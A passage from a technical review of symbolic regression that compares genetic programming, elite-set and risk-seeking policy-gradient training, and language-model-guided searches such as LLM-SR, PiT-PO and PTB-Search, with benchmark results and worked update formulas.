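| x^y | 100% | 7% |
| Average of all twelve | 75.2% | 60.1% |

Genetic programming did well on polynomials, probably because each extra power improves the fit and the search can add powers one at a time. The network did better on formulas whose parts are of little use on their own.

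Mundhenk and colleagues also tested a better version of genetic programming, with random restarts, four kinds of mutation and rules against implausible forms such as nested sines. Its average recovery rate was 88.7 per cent on almost the same twelve problems, compared with 83.6 per cent for DSR, the policy-gradient system from *Deep symbolic regression*. On the Livermore set of 22 formulas, which are mostly harder, it recovered 58.2 per cent and DSR recovered 30.4 per cent. There are no Livermore results for priority queue training alone, so the evidence for elite-set training remains limited.

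Results on real measurements depend heavily on whether the software runs properly. Cranmer collected nine laws that scientists first found in data, such as Kepler's third law, and used the original measurements where possible. Each method had five runs per law, with eight processor cores for up to an hour. PySR recovered the law in 35 of 45 runs, DSR in 22, and Operon, the genetic programming system behind PyOperon, in 9. But 17 of DSR's runs produced no usable expression, and it succeeded in 22 of the other 28, nearly the same proportion as PySR. Leaving out those 17 runs slightly favors DSR, because five of them were on the Rydberg formula, which no method recovered. Cranmer, who wrote PySR, acknowledges being more likely to find stable settings for it than for an unfamiliar package.

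SRBench is the field's main public benchmark. The original edition had 130 problems with known equations and 122 without, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). Each method could define complexity in its own way, so complexity scores could not be compared across methods. *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024) compares its own results with SRBench results on 100 slightly noisy Feynman equations. DSR found 23, three older genetic programming methods found 20, 24 and 26, and PySR, which also uses genetic programming, found 59. On these equations, the choice of genetic programming software mattered far more than the choice between DSR and the older programs.

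Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the benchmark in *Call for Action*, with 25 methods, 24 data sets and 30 runs of each. Every method had one processor core (plus a graphics card if it could use one), six hours for tuning and one hour for the search. No method was best on every data set. Three of the strongest methods on data without a known equation (Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD) use genetic programming. Most of the leading methods fit the constants in their equations.

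This edition provides little evidence about retraining, because it includes neither EqGPT nor priority queue training on its own. The most similar methods it includes are QLattice, which repeatedly updates a learned distribution over formulas, and uDSR, which combines a pretrained network with genetic programming and linear models.

The second half of the new benchmark includes Cranmer's nine laws. Only one method recovered any of them, and it recovered only Leavitt's law, which relates a star's brightness to its period. The closest formula for Kepler's law contained a hyperbolic tangent, yet its R² still rounded to 1.00. Data preparation may partly explain the contrast with PySR's earlier success. Aldeia and colleagues standardised every variable, which subtracts its mean and turns a simple power law into a longer formula.

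One method can also be more accurate while another recovers more of a function's structure. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* compares PyOperon with DSO, the successor to DSR, on three problems with exact but awkward solutions. For the force needed to stretch a stiff polymer, PyOperon's formula had a maximum error of 0.05 per cent and DSO's just under 0.15 per cent. For the logarithm of n!, PyOperon was again more accurate, but DSO recovered the next two levels of the exact continued fraction, so a scientist who wants to understand the function would learn more from DSO's formula.

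### What makes a comparison unfair

Limiting the number of candidates favours methods that spend a long time on each one, while limiting time favours fast code. Neither limit covers all the computation a method may use. One method in Cranmer's test, a transformer, had trained for weeks on billions of artificial formulas before its hour began, and it recovered none of the nine laws. Aldeia and colleagues also note that graphics cards are hard to compare with ordinary processors, and that some programs stop long before their time is up.

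The vocabulary can also decide which method does better. The genetic algorithm that lost to EqGPT, for example, could not build some of the terms it needed. A fairer test, which nobody has published, would give a genetic programming system EqGPT's 56 tokens as building blocks and the same handbook equations as its initial population.

### Networks that seed genetic programming

The two methods are easy to combine because the network's batch and genetic programming's population are both lists of formulas. In Mundhenk and colleagues' hybrid, a small network generates a batch, which becomes the starting population for about 25 generations of genetic programming. The network then trains on the best formulas from those generations along with its own batch, and generates a new batch to start the next round of genetic programming.

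The researchers removed the parts in turn and measured exact recovery on 37 formulas, with 25 runs of each and a margin of about 1.5 points.

| Version | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Full hybrid, with priority queue training | 74.9% |
| Network trains only on genetic programming's formulas | 74.8% |
| Network trains only on its own formulas | 66.3% |
| Network seeds the population but never trains | 66.0% |
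| Genetic programming alone, from random formulas | 63.6% |
| Network alone (DSR) | 45.2% |

Retraining added nine points when the training set included formulas that genetic programming had improved, but training the network only on its own output was no better than leaving it unchanged. This supports improving candidates before fine-tuning, and suggests that a few generations of genetic programming would be a good way to do it. The number of generations matters. GEGL, a rival system that runs only one generation between training steps, recovered 64.1 per cent. Two kinds of policy gradient came within a point of priority queue training, so the choice of training rule made almost no difference.

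Retraining adds less when the network is already pretrained. *DIGEST* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) seeds genetic programming with formulas from one layer block of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and after each restart trains the block on one formula drawn from the ten best. On the Livermore formulas, random seeding recovered 66.9 per cent, the frozen block 72.9 and the retrained block 74.0. Retraining thus added six successes in 550 runs, which could easily be luck. On the Nguyen formulas, the frozen block did no better than random seeding (90.7 against 91.0 per cent), and retraining raised recovery to 93.3.

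Retraining helped more when the search used all the language model's layers. The full model recovered 73.1 per cent of the Livermore formulas when only its input and output layers were updated, and 79.3 per cent with light updates throughout the network, made with a method called LoRA. With LoRA, the search took 20 minutes on average, compared with two for genetic programming from random seeds. Jin and colleagues held the number of evaluations fixed, so they did not test what genetic programming could find in 20 minutes.

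A model can also guide the mutations. Han, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Mathematical Equations with Diffusion Language Model*, put a pretrained model's best formula in a separate subpopulation. When a mutation grows a new branch, the program samples the symbols according to the model's probabilities instead of uniformly. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

### Language models that steer PySR

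General language models can contribute scientific knowledge without writing every candidate. LaSR, which Grayeli and colleagues built on PySR, replaces a small share of ordinary mutations and recombinations with requests to a language model. The model also summarises what the good formulas have in common, and later requests include those summaries.

With a small model handling 1 per cent of the steps, LaSR solved 67 of the 100 Feynman equations, compared with PySR's 59. Three stronger configurations, each tried only on the equations still unsolved, brought the total to 72. Repeated attempts with PySR alone solved no more equations. LaSR performed substantially worse without the variable names, so much of the benefit came from knowing what the symbols meant, and some of it may have been recall of famous equations. But LaSR also achieved an R² of 0.91 on 41 invented equations, compared with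 PySR's 0.07, so recall cannot explain all of the benefit.

Another approach restricts the language model to planning. In *Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), it reads the results of earlier rounds and chooses the variables, the maximum depth of the formulas and the length of the next PySR run. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, tested how far such a model's authority should extend. They compared five arrangements on 74 Feynman equations:

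- PySR alone
- a language model that plans the search, while PySR finds the formulas and numerical rules select them
- the same arrangement, except that the language model selects the formulas
- a language model that writes the formulas, with a numerical routine fitting the constants
- two existing systems, LLM-SR and DrSR, that rely on a language model throughout

Planning alone gave the best predictions, slightly ahead of planning and selecting, and both did much better than the rest. Letting the language model select formulas made results vary more between runs and led to poor choices on an oscillator equation where the candidates differed only slightly in error. The planning version used about 4 per cent as many language-model tokens as LLM-SR. These results measure the share of predictions within 10 per cent of the truth, not exact recovery. Famous equations again give the language model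 an advantage over plain PySR.

Xie and colleagues also applied the planner to lithium-ion batteries, where there is no known law to recall. In the formula it produced, a battery's life is shorter the more its discharge curve shifts between cycles 10 and 100, with a change of slope at a shift of 0.041 ampere-hours. On 40 cells not used in the search, the formula had an R² of 0.83.

Newer systems have the language model do more work between scored formulas. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives each separate population an AI agent that runs its own experiments on the data before submitting a formula. On twelve problems from LLM-SRBench, the system recovered more equations than PySR or the same system without experiments.

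### When to use each method

Genetic programming is the better first choice when scoring a candidate takes milliseconds, the law probably uses ordinary operators, and there is no collection of related equations to learn from. It needs no training or graphics card. PySR, a genetic programming tool, also returns the most accurate equation it found at each length, which is useful when nobody knows how heavily to penalise length.

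Retraining is more useful when scoring candidates is slow enough that good first guesses matter, when a relevant handbook exists, or when the equation is likely to contain combinations that help only when complete. This argument is reasonable, but it is based mostly on how the methods work rather than on direct tests.

When candidates can be scored quickly and the starting model is relevant to the problem, a hybrid of the two methods is the natural choice. The hybrid is worth running first with the model frozen, and then with the model retrained on the formulas that genetic programming has improved. If retraining makes the search ten times slower, the frozen version should get ten times as many candidates for a fair comparison.

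## Choosing between training on the best candidates and reinforcement learning

In Mundhenk and colleagues' hybrid, the rule for training the network made almost no difference, probably because genetic programming had already improved the formulas before each update. The rule matters much more when a network searches alone. One network recovers 47 per cent of the Nguyen formulas when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, 75 per cent when trained on an elite set, and 84 per cent when trained with a form of reinforcement learning that closely resembles elite-set training.

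### The two updates side by side

Reinforcement learning treats the score as a reward R and tries to raise the model's average reward, Σ p(x) R(x). The reward of a given formula does not depend on the model's weights, so the gradient of this sum is Σ R(x) ∇p(x). Because ∇p(x) equals p(x) ∇log p(x), the gradient is also the average of R(x) ∇log p(x) over the model's own candidates, and a batch is enough to estimate it. This estimate is the policy gradient. Here it is next to the elite-set update, for a batch of N candidates and an elite set of k:

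Elite set: (1/k) Σ ∇log p(xᵢ), summed over the elite set

Policy gradient: (1/N) Σ (R(xᵢ) − b) ∇log p(xᵢ), summed over the whole batch

The term ∇log p(xᵢ) is the change in the model's weights that raises the probability of candidate xᵢ fastest. Both rules add up these changes and differ only in how much each candidate counts. The baseline b is usually a running average of recent rewards.

Suppose the model from the five-structure example generates a batch of 100 candidates containing one copy of Burgers' equation. The average reward is 0.517, which can serve as the baseline, and the elite set is the ten best candidates.

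| Structure | Score | Copies | Weight per copy, elite set | Weight per copy, policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_t + u_x | 0.45 | 50 | 0 | −0.067 |
| u_t + u_xx | 0.52 | 30 | 0 | +0.003 |
| u_t + u_x + u_xx | 0.63 | 15 | 1 for five copies, 0 for ten | +0.113 |
| u_t + u u_x | 0.80 | 4 | 1 | +0.283 |
| u_t + u u_x + u_xx (correct) | 0.905 | 1 | 1 | +0.388 |

The policy gradient also uses the poor candidates, so it lowers the probability of u_t + u_x, which appears 50 times among them. This extra information isn't very helpful, since ruling out one formula barely narrows down which of the millions of others is good. Penalizing poor candidates can also hurt the search, because once the average reward has risen to 0.7, the policy gradient also lowers the probability of u_t + u_x + u_xx, and with it the term u_xx, which the correct equation needs. Elite-set training lowers the probability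 of rejected formulas only indirectly, by making others more likely.

Elite-set training needs no baseline, but in reinforcement learning the baseline makes the estimate of the policy gradient much less noisy. It does not change the gradient on average, because Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) is the gradient of Σ p(x), which is zero since the probabilities always sum to 1. Without the baseline, every weight in the table would be positive, and the 50 copies of u_t + u_x would receive 44 per cent of the total push. Such pushes cancel out over many batches, but in any single batch they mostly reinforce whatever the model happened to write.

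Weighting by margin makes the policy gradient sensitive to the scale of the reward. Suppose two formulas have normalised errors of 0.01 and 0.001. If the reward is 1/(1 + error), their rewards are 0.990 and 0.999, and the policy gradient hardly distinguishes them. If the reward is minus the natural logarithm of the error, their rewards are 4.6 and 6.9. Both rewards rank formulas in the same order, so the elite set would be the same with either one.

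Elite-set training can use formulas from any source, including sparse regression or a textbook. Reinforcement learning is more restricted because the policy gradient is an average over the current model's candidates. A formula from an earlier round or another program therefore needs a correction factor of p_new(x)/p_old(x), which can become very large. Modern versions compute this ratio for each token and ignore any further gain once it leaves a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2. Raising the probability of each token by a factor of 1.2 makes an eight-token formula about 4.3 times as likely, so one batch allows only a modest update.

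### Why a high average is the wrong target

A model that always writes u_t + u u_x has an average reward of 0.80. A second model writes the correct equation, Burgers' equation, once in 20 attempts and u_t + u_x otherwise, for an average of 0.47. The policy gradient favours the first model for its higher average reward, even though that model will never find Burgers' equation and the second almost certainly will in a batch of 100.

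In principle, maximizing the average score and finding the best formula are compatible aims. *Deep Symbolic Optimization* (Hayes, Leno Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model can put all its probability on any single formula, and one formula is the best, then the model with the highest possible average writes only that formula. Before it reaches that point, however, training can raise the average for a long time by making the model write mediocre formulas more consistently.

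The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, and Hayes and colleagues also work out what it does to the target. Maximising the average reward plus λ times the entropy leads to

p(x) ∝ exp(R(x)/λ)

They give the case λ = 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best formula would then be at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst, so the model would keep generating mostly poor formulas. With λ = 0.005, the value used in the experiments below, a formula whose reward is 0.05 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely. A small bonus therefore slows the narrowing without changing its outcome.

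### Deep symbolic regression

Petersen and colleagues changed the target instead. Their system, DSR, uses a small recurrent network that starts with no training. When it writes a token, its input is not the previous token but the new token's parent and sibling in the formula's tree. In sin(cx)/log(y), which the network writes as

÷, sin, ×, c, x, log, y

the token before "log" is x, deep inside the other branch. The parent and sibling of "log" are ÷ and sin, which say far more about what belongs there.

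The program enforces a few rules by giving zero probability to any token that would break them. Formulas must have between 4 and 30 tokens, an operator's arguments cannot all be constants, and neither log(exp(x)) nor a sine inside a cosine may appear. This wastes no candidates, because the rules apply while each formula is being written. Genetic programming has to reject offspring after making them, and there the same rules cut recovery of the Nguyen formulas from 60.1 to 32.3 per cent.

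After an optimiser has fitted any constants, the reward is

R = 1/(1 + NRMSE)

where NRMSE is the normalised root-mean-square error. A perfect formula earns 1, and one that only predicts the mean earns 0.5. There is no penalty for length apart from the 30-token limit.

DSR then maximises the average reward of the top fraction ε of candidates instead of the average over all of them. For the two models above and an ε of 5 per cent, this target is 0.80 for the first and 0.905 for the second, so it favours the one that finds the equation. Petersen and colleagues call the resulting update the risk-seeking policy gradient:

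(1/εN) Σ (R(xᵢ) − R_ε) ∇log p(xᵢ), summed over candidates with R(xᵢ) ≥ R_ε

The baseline must be R_ε, the reward a candidate needs to be in the top fraction, because that fraction has a fixed size. If the model writes a good formula more often, a candidate at the threshold has to drop out, so the net gain is the good formula's reward minus R_ε.

Replacing R(xᵢ) − R_ε with 1 turns this formula into the elite-set update on the current batch. Both rules ignore candidates below the threshold, and neither directly lowers the probability of any candidate. They differ only in that this formula weights each candidate by its margin above the threshold. In the batch of 100, with ε at 10 per cent, the threshold is 0.63. Copies of u_t + u_x + u_xx get no weight, each copy of u_t + u u_x gets 0.17, and the correct equation gets 0.275. The correct equation receives 29 per cent of the upward push, compared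 with 12 per cent under the ordinary policy gradient and 10 per cent under elite-set training.

The margin also limits how far the update reinforces a single formula. When copies of one formula fill the whole top fraction, the threshold equals their reward, so every weight is zero and only the entropy bonus still changes the model. A wrong formula can therefore take over roughly the top 5 per cent of the output before the update stops reinforcing it. Elite-set training has no such limit and keeps raising the probability of the formulas in its elite set until it finds better ones.

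### Three training rules on the Nguyen formulas

The most direct comparison comes from the same experiments. Petersen and colleagues trained their network with three different rules and kept everything else the same: the constraints, the parent and sibling inputs, and a budget of 2 million candidates. They tried 81 combinations of settings for each rule, and all three did best with batches of 1,000 candidates, or about 2,000 rounds. The risk-seeking rule learned from the top 50 formulas in each batch, and priority queue training learned from the ten best found so far. The table gives exact recovery over 100 runs for the six formulas on which the rules differed most, and the average for all twelve.

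| Formula | Risk-seeking | Priority queue | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 99% | 47% |
| x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 86% | 4% |
| x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 93% | 1% |
| sin(x²) cos(x) − 1 | 72% | 73% | 5% |
| log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) | 35% | 41% | 3% |
| √x | 96% | 21% | 5% |
| Average of all twelve | 83.6% | 75.2% | 46.7% |

The ordinary policy gradient is clearly the worst of the three, as it was in Abolafia and colleagues' tests on short programs. The runs on √x show the mismatch between average reward and the quality of the best formulas. The ordinary rule ended training with a higher average reward over the whole batch than the risk-seeking rule, but its best formulas stopped improving early, while the risk-seeking rule's best formulas kept improving to the end.

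The risk-seeking rule's lead over priority queue training is less solid than the averages suggest, because most of it comes from √x. On the other eleven formulas, the risk-seeking rule averages 82.5 per cent and priority queue training 80.1 per cent. The vocabulary has no square root, so the network has to write something like exp((x/(x + x)) · log x), whose parts help little until they are all in place. A queue of ten decent approximations may keep pulling the network back towards them, and the brake in the risk-seeking rule should help prevent this.

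The pattern was the same on four harder variants, where the risk-seeking rule averaged 59.0 per cent, the priority queue 40.5 and the ordinary policy gradient 0.2. Most of the gap between the first two comes from one formula, sin(x²) cos(x) − 2, on which they scored 87 and 25 per cent. On five variants with constants to fit, they scored 100 and 98 per cent. The two rules therefore perform similarly on most formulas, but the risk-seeking rule is occasionally far better.

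The two methods differ more clearly when the rewards are noisy. Petersen and colleagues added random errors to the rewards on the sixth-degree polynomial from the Nguyen set. Recovery with the risk-seeking rule stayed stable even when the errors were large, but with priority queue training it came to depend on luck. A formula that gets one lucky score stays in the queue, while under the risk-seeking rule it affects only a single update.

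All of this concerns networks that start untrained and train for about 2,000 rounds. EqGPT starts with a trained model and runs for five rounds, so a method for keeping its candidates varied has much less time to make a difference.

### What surrounds the training rule

Petersen and colleagues also removed the focus on the top fraction, the entropy bonus and the constraints from DSR, individually and in combination. No single removal lowered recovery drastically, but some combinations did. The parts partly compensate for one another, so a comparison that changes only one can understate its importance.

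In the same group's later work, the training rule is one of several replaceable components. Deep Symbolic Optimization, the framework that grew out of DSR, can train with the risk-seeking rule, priority queue training or both, start from a pretrained network, and use genetic programming to improve the candidates. *A Unified Framework for Deep Symbolic Regression*, by Landajuela, Lee and colleagues, describes uDSR, which combines several such components.

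An outside test gives a rough idea of how much the additions help. In *SR-Scientist*, Xia, Sun and Liu (2025) allowed DSR and uDSR 100,000 candidates for each synthetic problem in LLM-SRBench. They counted a formula as a success if it predicted the test points to within 1 per cent, excluding the worst 5 per cent of points. DSR solved none of the problems and uDSR solved 29.5 per cent, the same share as PySR. Several things changed at once, so this is not a clean ablation, but the difference is much larger than any between the risk-seeking rule and priority queue training.

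### DISCOVER and differential equations

DSR searches for a formula for one target column and cannot write derivatives. *DISCOVER* (Du, Chen and Zhang, 2022) extends it to differential equations of the form u_t = F(u, u_x, …). Its vocabulary includes first, second and third derivatives as operators that can act on any expression. DISCOVER can therefore build (u u_x)_x, while EqGPT can write such a term only if its vocabulary already contains it. DISCOVER's formulas are longer, however, because u_xx takes more than one token.

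To score a candidate, the program cuts its tree at the top-level plus and minus signs and treats each piece as a term. Sparse regression then fits a coefficient to every term in one calculation, which avoids DSR's slow search for constants. One candidate in their example was

u_t = u_xx − u + 0.125(u + u)³

Since (u + u)³ is 8u³, the last term is u³, so this is exactly the Chafee–Infante equation, one of the five test cases. The update applies the risk-seeking policy gradient to the top fraction of each batch.

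DISCOVER found all five equations with average coefficient errors below 2 per cent, even with 10 per cent noise on the three standard equations and 1 per cent on the two unusual ones. The unusual ones were u_t = (u u_x)_x, which describes a thick fluid spreading under gravity, and an equation containing u_x/x. Sparse regression on an ordinary list of terms cannot find either. A genetic algorithm called SGA also found all five, though Du and colleagues report that DISCOVER was more efficient. They did not try elite-set training on the same generator.

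### PiT-PO: reinforcement learning on a language model during the search

*LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) brought in-search reinforcement learning to general language models. Its system, PiT-PO, prompts the model with earlier good equations, as LLM-SR does, but also updates the model's weights during the search.

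The update is group-relative. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's weight, its advantage, is

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If four equations earn rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 6, their advantages are −0.58 three times and +1.73. The baseline is the group's own mean reward, so each equation is compared only with others written from the same prompt, which helps when some prompts are worse than others. But dividing by the standard deviation hides how large the improvement was. Rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 2.04 give the same advantages, so the best of four similarly poor equations is reinforced as strongly as one that is far better than the rest of its group.

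The reward has three parts:

R = −log(mean squared error) − 0.005 × (number of nodes in the formula's tree) − physical penalties

The length penalty is very weak, since cutting the squared error to a tenth adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as removing 460 nodes would. The physical penalties are 1.0 for inconsistent units, 0.5 for a function that is not smooth, and further amounts for breaking rules specific to the field. They apply only once the error has fallen below a thousandth of its initial value, because a strict check at the start could discard promising forms. These weights make physical consistency a soft constraint, although the paper describes it as a hard one, because an equation with inconsistent units can offset the penalty with a squared error 2.7 times smaller.

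#### Penalising a single term

PiT-PO's most original part deals with useless terms that spread because they appear in good equations. A group-relative update normally gives every token in an equation the same advantage. PiT-PO looks at the fitted coefficients and marks a term as redundant if its coefficient makes up 1 per cent or less of the sum of all their absolute values. It then subtracts a penalty from the advantage of that term's tokens:

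penalty = 0.5 × max(0, −log |coefficient|)

Suppose the best equation in a group of four has coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.001. The third term's penalty is 3.45, so its tokens have an advantage of 1.73 − 3.45 = −1.72, while the tokens of the other two terms keep +1.73. One update therefore reinforces the two useful terms and suppresses the third. An elite-set loop can get much the same effect by deleting the third term before fine-tuning.

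A theorem supports the idea. If the true coefficients lie between known limits, a term whose fitted coefficient is small enough, after allowing for overlap with other terms, cannot belong to the true equation. But the 1 per cent rule does not check the theorem's conditions, and the size of a coefficient depends on the units and on how large the term itself is. The KdV equation in DISCOVER's tests shows what can go wrong:

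u_t = −u u_x − 0.0025 u_xxx

The coefficient of u_xxx is only 0.25 per cent of the total, so PiT-PO's rule would mark the term as redundant and penalise its tokens by 3.0, although the equation is wrong without it. Comparing how much each term contributes to the fit would be safer than comparing coefficients.

#### Results against LLM-SR

Wang and colleagues ran PiT-PO for 2,500 iterations with four separate populations and four equations per prompt. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, and a penalty with weight 0.01 kept the model close to its starting point. They trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA, rank 16) on compressed Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, so that everything fitted on one consumer graphics card.

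PiT-PO's clearest gain over LLM-SR was on a simulated oscillator whose acceleration has five terms, including x cos x and a product of position and velocity. With the 8-billion-parameter model, LLM-SR predicted 59.6 per cent of test points to within 0.1 per cent, and PiT-PO predicted 100 per cent. LLM-SR also reached 100 per cent with a larger frozen model, Mixtral, but PiT-PO was the only method to find the exact equation. Its normalised error was about 10⁻³⁰, which is rounding error, compared with about 10⁻¹¹ for LLM-SR with Mixtral. LLM-SR's prompts kept including wrong terms from early equations that fitted well, and its search did not get past them.

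The gains were smaller on the other three problems in that set. PiT-PO raised the share of points within 10 per cent from 4.9 to 10.4 per cent for bacterial growth and from 77.7 to 84.5 per cent for the stretching of aluminium. On a second oscillator, both methods were almost perfect. The added training takes time, but PiT-PO still reached lower errors on all four problems when both methods had 25,000 seconds (about seven hours).

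LLM-SRBench measures whether the structure is right, again with the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Problems | LLM-SR | PiT-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics equations | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| Chemistry | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| Biology | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| Physics | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Materials science | 4.1% | 12.0% |

PiT-PO is ahead in every row, but the gain is modest. It solves roughly 58 of the 239 problems, compared with 47 for the other method. The language model that judges the answers disagrees with people about 5 per cent of the time, or on about a dozen problems, which is close to the size of the gain, though its errors need not favour either method.

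Wang and colleagues also searched for a correction to a standard model of turbulence, for air or water flowing over a row of hills. Some of the physical checks needed a computationally demanding flow simulation, so the program ran them only when an equation beat every earlier one. In a flow solver, the final equation came closer to a detailed reference simulation than the standard model did, and it predicted the turbulent stresses more accurately than LLM-SR's equation. The stress comparison used the flow that supplied the training data, so it doesn't show how well the correction would work for hills of another shape.

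These results don't show how much the weight updates contributed. Removing either the physical penalties or the token penalties made performance clearly worse, particularly outside the range of the data, but no ablation keeps both kinds of penalty with frozen weights or updates the weights without either penalty. LLM-SR with frozen weights might achieve much of the gain if it ranked its stored equations by PiT-PO's reward and deleted negligible terms before showing the equations to the model. Wang and colleagues also didn't try fine-tuning on an elite set in place of the group-relative update, so their results don't show which suits a language model better.

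### Training before the search

Reinforcement learning can also take place before the search, across many problems. Xia and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter language model this way, using group-relative updates on 1,024 invented problems. The model writes code to analyse the data and submits several equations per attempt. The reward depends only on the best equation in each attempt, and rises on a logarithmic scale as the average error falls, from 0 at 100 per cent to 1 at 0.1 per cent. This avoids the averaging problem within an attempt, because bad equations don't lower the reward if another is good.

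Training raised the share of LLM-SRBench's synthetic problems solved to within 1 per cent from 32.3 to 40.9 per cent. A model with 120 billion parameters reached 63.6 per cent without this training, so using a better model helped more than training did. In this approach, the model learns a general skill before the search and then stays fixed, so it cannot adapt to the particular equation a scientist wants to find.

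### Matching the rule to the search

Training on the best candidates is the better default for a search like EqGPT's, which has exact scores, a pretrained generator and only a few rounds. It needs no baseline or carefully scaled reward, and it can learn from formulas that other methods found. The choice of update rule matters even less if genetic programming or a local search improves the candidates before each update, so the simplest rule is enough in that case.

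The risk-seeking policy gradient is the better choice when the search starts from an untrained network and runs for thousands of rounds, or when the same formula can get a different score each time. It is also worth trying when an elite-set search keeps settling on the same good but imperfect formulas. Switching takes little work, because the search only has to select the top 5 per cent from the current batch alone and multiply each formula's term in the training loss by how far its reward exceeds the cutoff. The reward should then be on a scale where the differences that matter are large, such as the logarithm of the error.

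Group-relative updates suit a large language model that works from many prompts, because each prompt has its own baseline. They can also penalize one bad term in an otherwise good equation, which is useful when the program can identify the term but cannot easily remove it from the code. The ordinary policy gradient makes sense only when the average quality of the answers matters, as when a model gets only one attempt at each new data set.

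## Deciding whether to update the model's weights at all

Elite-set training and reinforcement learning both change the model's weights during the search, which is worthwhile only if they outperform searches that keep the weights frozen. A frozen search lets a researcher use a commercial model whose weights are not available, and it removes the risk that training will make a useful term rare. The simplest frozen search is independent sampling, which draws every candidate from the same model and prompt and keeps the best one. More elaborate frozen searches put good candidates back into the prompt or keep written notes on what has worked.

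### Good candidates in the prompt

LLM-SR shows the model two earlier equations in each prompt, written as numbered versions of a Python function, and the model writes four attempts at the next version. Shojaee and colleagues keep ten separate populations of equations and add an equation to its population only if it beats the best one already there. Every four hours, the program deletes the five weakest populations and restarts each with the best equation from one of the survivors.

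The program also favours better equations when it picks the two examples. It chooses among groups of equations with equal scores, with probabilities proportional to

exp(−mean squared error / τ)

where τ starts at 0.1 and falls as the population grows. With τ at 0.1, an equation with an error of 0.1 is 7.4 times as likely to appear as one with an error of 0.3. But an equation with an error of 0.0001 is only 1.1 times as likely to appear as one with an error of 0.01, although its error is a hundred times smaller. Choosing by rank would avoid this, as it does for elite sets.

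LLM4ED, described in *Large Language Models for Automatic Equation Discovery of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), applies the idea to differential equations. It prompts a language model for ten equations per round, alternating between two kinds of prompt. One contains good equations and their scores, with instructions to drop redundant terms and add new ones. The other contains the equations without scores, with instructions to recombine and mutate them. On six known equations, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds each, the alternating version found the right equation in more than 80 per cent of runs. Either prompt alone did worse over 50 rounds, though recombination and mutation alone also passed 80 per cent on every equation when run for 100 rounds.

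That experiment compares two kinds of feedback, so it does not show how well the model would have done with none. An ablation of LLM-SR tests this more directly. On one oscillator problem, removing the feedback raised the normalised error from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.10. This is evidence that feedback helps only if the version without it sampled as many equations.

### An audit with equal budgets

*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) compared feedback with independent sampling, giving each the same number of model calls. The main test used 25 problems from LLM-SRBench, with three runs of each, and every method could make 100 calls to the same frozen DeepSeek model. A run counts as solved in the table if its equation has a normalised error below 10⁻⁶ on data from outside the range used in the search.

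| Method | Median out-of-domain error | Runs solved (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.049 | 16 |
| Earlier equations in the prompt | 0.045 | 16 |
| Several earlier equations, with instructions to combine them | 0.200 | 11 |
| Pooled terms and one regression | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 50 |

Showing the model its earlier equations made almost no difference, and asking it to combine their best parts made the results worse. Nearly 99 per cent of the combined equations were valid, so faulty syntax does not explain the drop.

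The quality of the first proposals largely determined whether a run succeeded. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful run, the successful run had the better first proposals 95.9 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.959). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a run that starts with a nearly correct equation needs little improvement.

The last row of the table shows Li's own method, PTB-Search. It splits 100 independent proposals into their terms, pools these with a standard list of simple functions, and searches for the set of up to six terms that best fits the data, using least squares to set the coefficients. When Li let it use terms from only one proposal, the median error rose to 0.022, so the method depends on combining terms from different equations. Repeating the procedure on its own results for four more generations brought no reliable gain. The number of solved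 runs fell from 50 to 47, then rose to 51 and stayed there.

It also matters that the regression evaluates terms together. With the small Llama model described below, Li compared several ways of choosing terms from identical lists. Methods that scored whole sets solved 165 to 169 of 717 runs, while methods that ranked terms one at a time solved 74 to 78. Ranking terms individually can miss pairs like the two forces on the wind, because each looks useless unless the other is included.

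PTB-Search directly combines correct terms from different candidates, which retraining does indirectly. If the equation is a sum of terms, one regression can combine them without any training.

Using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, PTB-Search predicted the test points to within 10 per cent on 73.2 per cent of all 239 problems in LLM-SRBench. LLM-SR did so on 49.2 per cent, with ten times as many calls to the same model. Most of the lead came from the synthetic problems, where PTB-Search reached 95 per cent and LLM-SR 58 per cent. On the rearranged physics equations, many of which are not simple sums, PTB-Search reached 48 per cent and LLM-SR 39 per cent.

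These figures measure only how well the equations fit the data. A language-model judge accepted just 1 per cent of PTB-Search's equations as having the right structure, or 2 per cent after simplification, compared with 20 per cent for LLM-SR in the benchmark's own results. Li argues that a sum of six terms will rarely match a compact formula, however accurate its predictions. This is a fair point, but a scientist who wants the underlying law would still need to find it.

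The language model's contribution was also smaller than the headline result suggests. With the standard list of functions alone, the same regression solved 160 of 717 runs. Adding the Llama model's terms lowered the median error but reduced the number of runs solved to 135.

The audit tested only frozen models, so it provides no direct evidence against fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes which equations the model tends to write, instead of only showing it a few good ones in the prompt. But the audit does suggest that plain sampling is a baseline a fine-tuning loop must beat, and few have been tested against it. PiT-PO, for example, beat LLM-SR, whose feedback may add little to plain sampling.

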